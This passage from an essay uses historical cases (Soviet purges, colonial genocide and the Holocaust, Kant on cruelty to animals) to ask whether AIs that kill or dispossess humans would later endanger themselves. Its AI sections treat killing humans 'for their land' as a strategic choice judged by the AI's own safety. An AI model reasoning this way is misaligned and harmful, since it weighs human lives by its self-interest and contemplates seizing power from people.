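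The Soviet Union is a clear example of killers becoming victims. In 1930 and 1931 the secret police deported about 1.8 million peasants as "kulaks", supposedly rich farmers who exploited the others. Nobody settled how rich a kulak had to be. Genrikh Yagoda helped run the deportations, and in 1938 the secret police shot him. They shot his successor, Nikolai Yezhov, in 1940. They also shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Communist Party's Central Committee chosen in 1934. The deportations may not have caused these shootings, because Stalin was behind both. But the deportations were evidence of what he was like, and a party official who understood that might have tried to leave the country.

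### Whether colonial violence came home

Several writers have argued that Europeans' violence abroad eventually returned to Europe. In 1950 the poet and politician Aimé Césaire wrote that the white bourgeois could not forgive Hitler for treating white people as Europeans had treated Arabs, Indians and Africans. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), the philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that Europeans had tested racial doctrine and rule by decree in their colonies, and that both then came back to Europe and mixed with antisemitism there.

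German troops in South West Africa, now Namibia, killed tens of thousands of Herero and Nama people between 1904 and 1908, many of them in camps. In his book *From Windhoek to Auschwitz?*, the historian Jürgen Zimmerer calls this the first genocide of the twentieth century. He has argued that it broke a taboo on exterminating whole peoples, and that the murder of the Jews would probably not have been possible without Germany's colonial experience, although he doesn't think that experience was the only cause.

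Gerwarth and Malinowski (2009), in *Hannah Arendt's Ghosts*, reply that other colonial powers had broken the taboo long before. In 1841 a French general spoke of exterminating the Arabs of Algeria to the last man. An American general in the Philippines told his men to shoot everybody over ten. If colonial killing led to killing in Europe, the countries with the longest colonial records should have done the worst of it. But Britain and France stayed democratic between the wars and never attempted genocide within Europe.

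Few of the killers were the same people, either. A soldier who was 20 in 1904 would have been close to 60 when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. Even if every veteran of South West Africa had taken part, they would have been a few thousand men in an army of 3 million. Gerwarth and Malinowski think the First World War, and the defeat, revolution and civil war that followed, explain much more. They find it plausible that some ideas about eugenics, settlement and racist law passed from the colonies to Europe, but say nobody has shown how far these affected the decisions that led to the Holocaust. An essay in African Arguments defends a looser link. It accepts that there was no direct route from Windhoek to Auschwitz, but describes a "trajectory" from the colonial mindset.

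The historian Dirk Schumann cautiously suggests that interwar Britain and France were more stable than Germany partly because they could still be violent in their colonies. If so, violence against outsiders helped keep insiders safe instead of spreading to them, though this is hard to test.

There is better evidence that violence spread from one group of outsiders to another. Gerwarth and Malinowski describe a shared "colonial archive" of knowledge about how to subdue and kill people. Of the 30 American generals in the Philippines, 26 had fought Native Americans. In the 1890s Spain forced Cuban civilians into guarded towns, where at least 155,000 died. Britain copied the method in South Africa, as did the United States in the Philippines and Germany in South West Africa. Being white did not protect the Boers once they were fighting Britain, and tens of thousands of them were imprisoned in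 the British camps.

If Césaire was right, most of the people in Europe who suffered the consequences of colonial violence had not committed it. The Nazis' victims were largely Jews, Poles and Soviet citizens, few of whom had played any part in conquering Africa. A C AI that cared only about itself might find that reassuring, but an A AI should not, because it could still be a victim even though it would have killed nobody.

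### From animals to people

Immanuel Kant told his students in the 1780s that we have no duties to animals themselves, but that a man who is cruel to them becomes hard in his dealings with people. He believed that butchers and surgeons could not sit on English juries because they were too used to death. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he wrote that cruelty to animals dulls our sympathy with their suffering, and that we need this sympathy to treat each other well.

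In *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates*, Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009) compared the number of slaughterhouse jobs with the number of arrests in 581 American counties outside the big cities from 1994 to 2002. To separate the effect of killing animals from that of hard, dirty work in general, they also looked at industries such as iron forging and industrial laundering. They controlled for unemployment, poverty, migration and the number of young men. Slaughterhouse employment was associated with more arrests than employment in the other industries, both overall and for violent crime, rape and other sex offences.

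The result fits Kant's claim, but the data are for whole counties, so they can't show that slaughterhouse workers committed the crimes. A new plant might bring in many strangers, or lead the police to make more arrests. People who take slaughterhouse jobs may also differ from people who work in laundries in ways the data missed. And most people who allow the killing never go near a slaughterhouse, so even a large effect on workers would be little evidence of an effect on meat eaters in general.

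Kant's explanation would not apply to AIs that were indifferent to humans, because they would have no sympathy with human suffering that killing could dull. It could apply to AIs that had some sympathy and killed humans anyway, perhaps after talking themselves into it. Those AIs might then find it easier to kill an A AI.

### How far these cases apply to AIs

Counting the killers who stayed safe could give a false picture. Historians have records of many massacres that people thought they could get away with, but few records of massacres that people decided against. Suppose 100 majorities think about robbing a minority. Eighty do nothing because they are afraid of being next. The other 20 go ahead, and 18 of those never suffer for it. A historian who looks only at robberies will find that 90 percent of the robbers stayed safe, even though fear of precedent stopped 80 of the 100 majorities.

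The survivors of a massacre also leave fewer records than the winners. Ryan notes that in Tasmania even the early belief in widespread massacre came from what the victors said. There is an opposite bias too, because disasters such as Nazi Germany attract far more attention than the many places where settlers took the land and lived quietly on it.

Human violence may spread for reasons that AIs lack. A soldier who has learned to hate one enemy can come to hate another, and a man trained to kill may be unfit for other work. Assadi thinks that wars of extermination have usually come from irrational ideology, or from groups carrying out threats they had made as a deterrent. An AI that killed humans for their land wouldn't need a new enemy afterwards. But human feeling also protected insiders. A farmer in Ohio had a vote, a gun and many relatives, and his neighbours would have been horrified if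 soldiers had marched him to Oklahoma. An AI might have none of these protections.

Most of these outsiders had never shared a legal system with the insiders, as Assadi could fairly object, but the Cherokees partly had and German Jews had completely. German Jews had had equal rights across Germany since 1871, and owned shops, banks and houses under the same laws as everyone else. In the 1930s the state and their neighbours took most of this from them. Other German shopkeepers did not panic about their own shops, and many were glad to lose a competitor or buy him out cheaply. This counts against Assadi, since it suggests that owners can calmly watch fellow owners lose legal protection if the line between insiders and outsiders is clear enough.

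But those shopkeepers did not expect a more capable kind of German to arrive in 20 years and make them useless. An A AI would expect something very similar, so it would be more like the people who heard Galen's sermon and knew they would one day be old.
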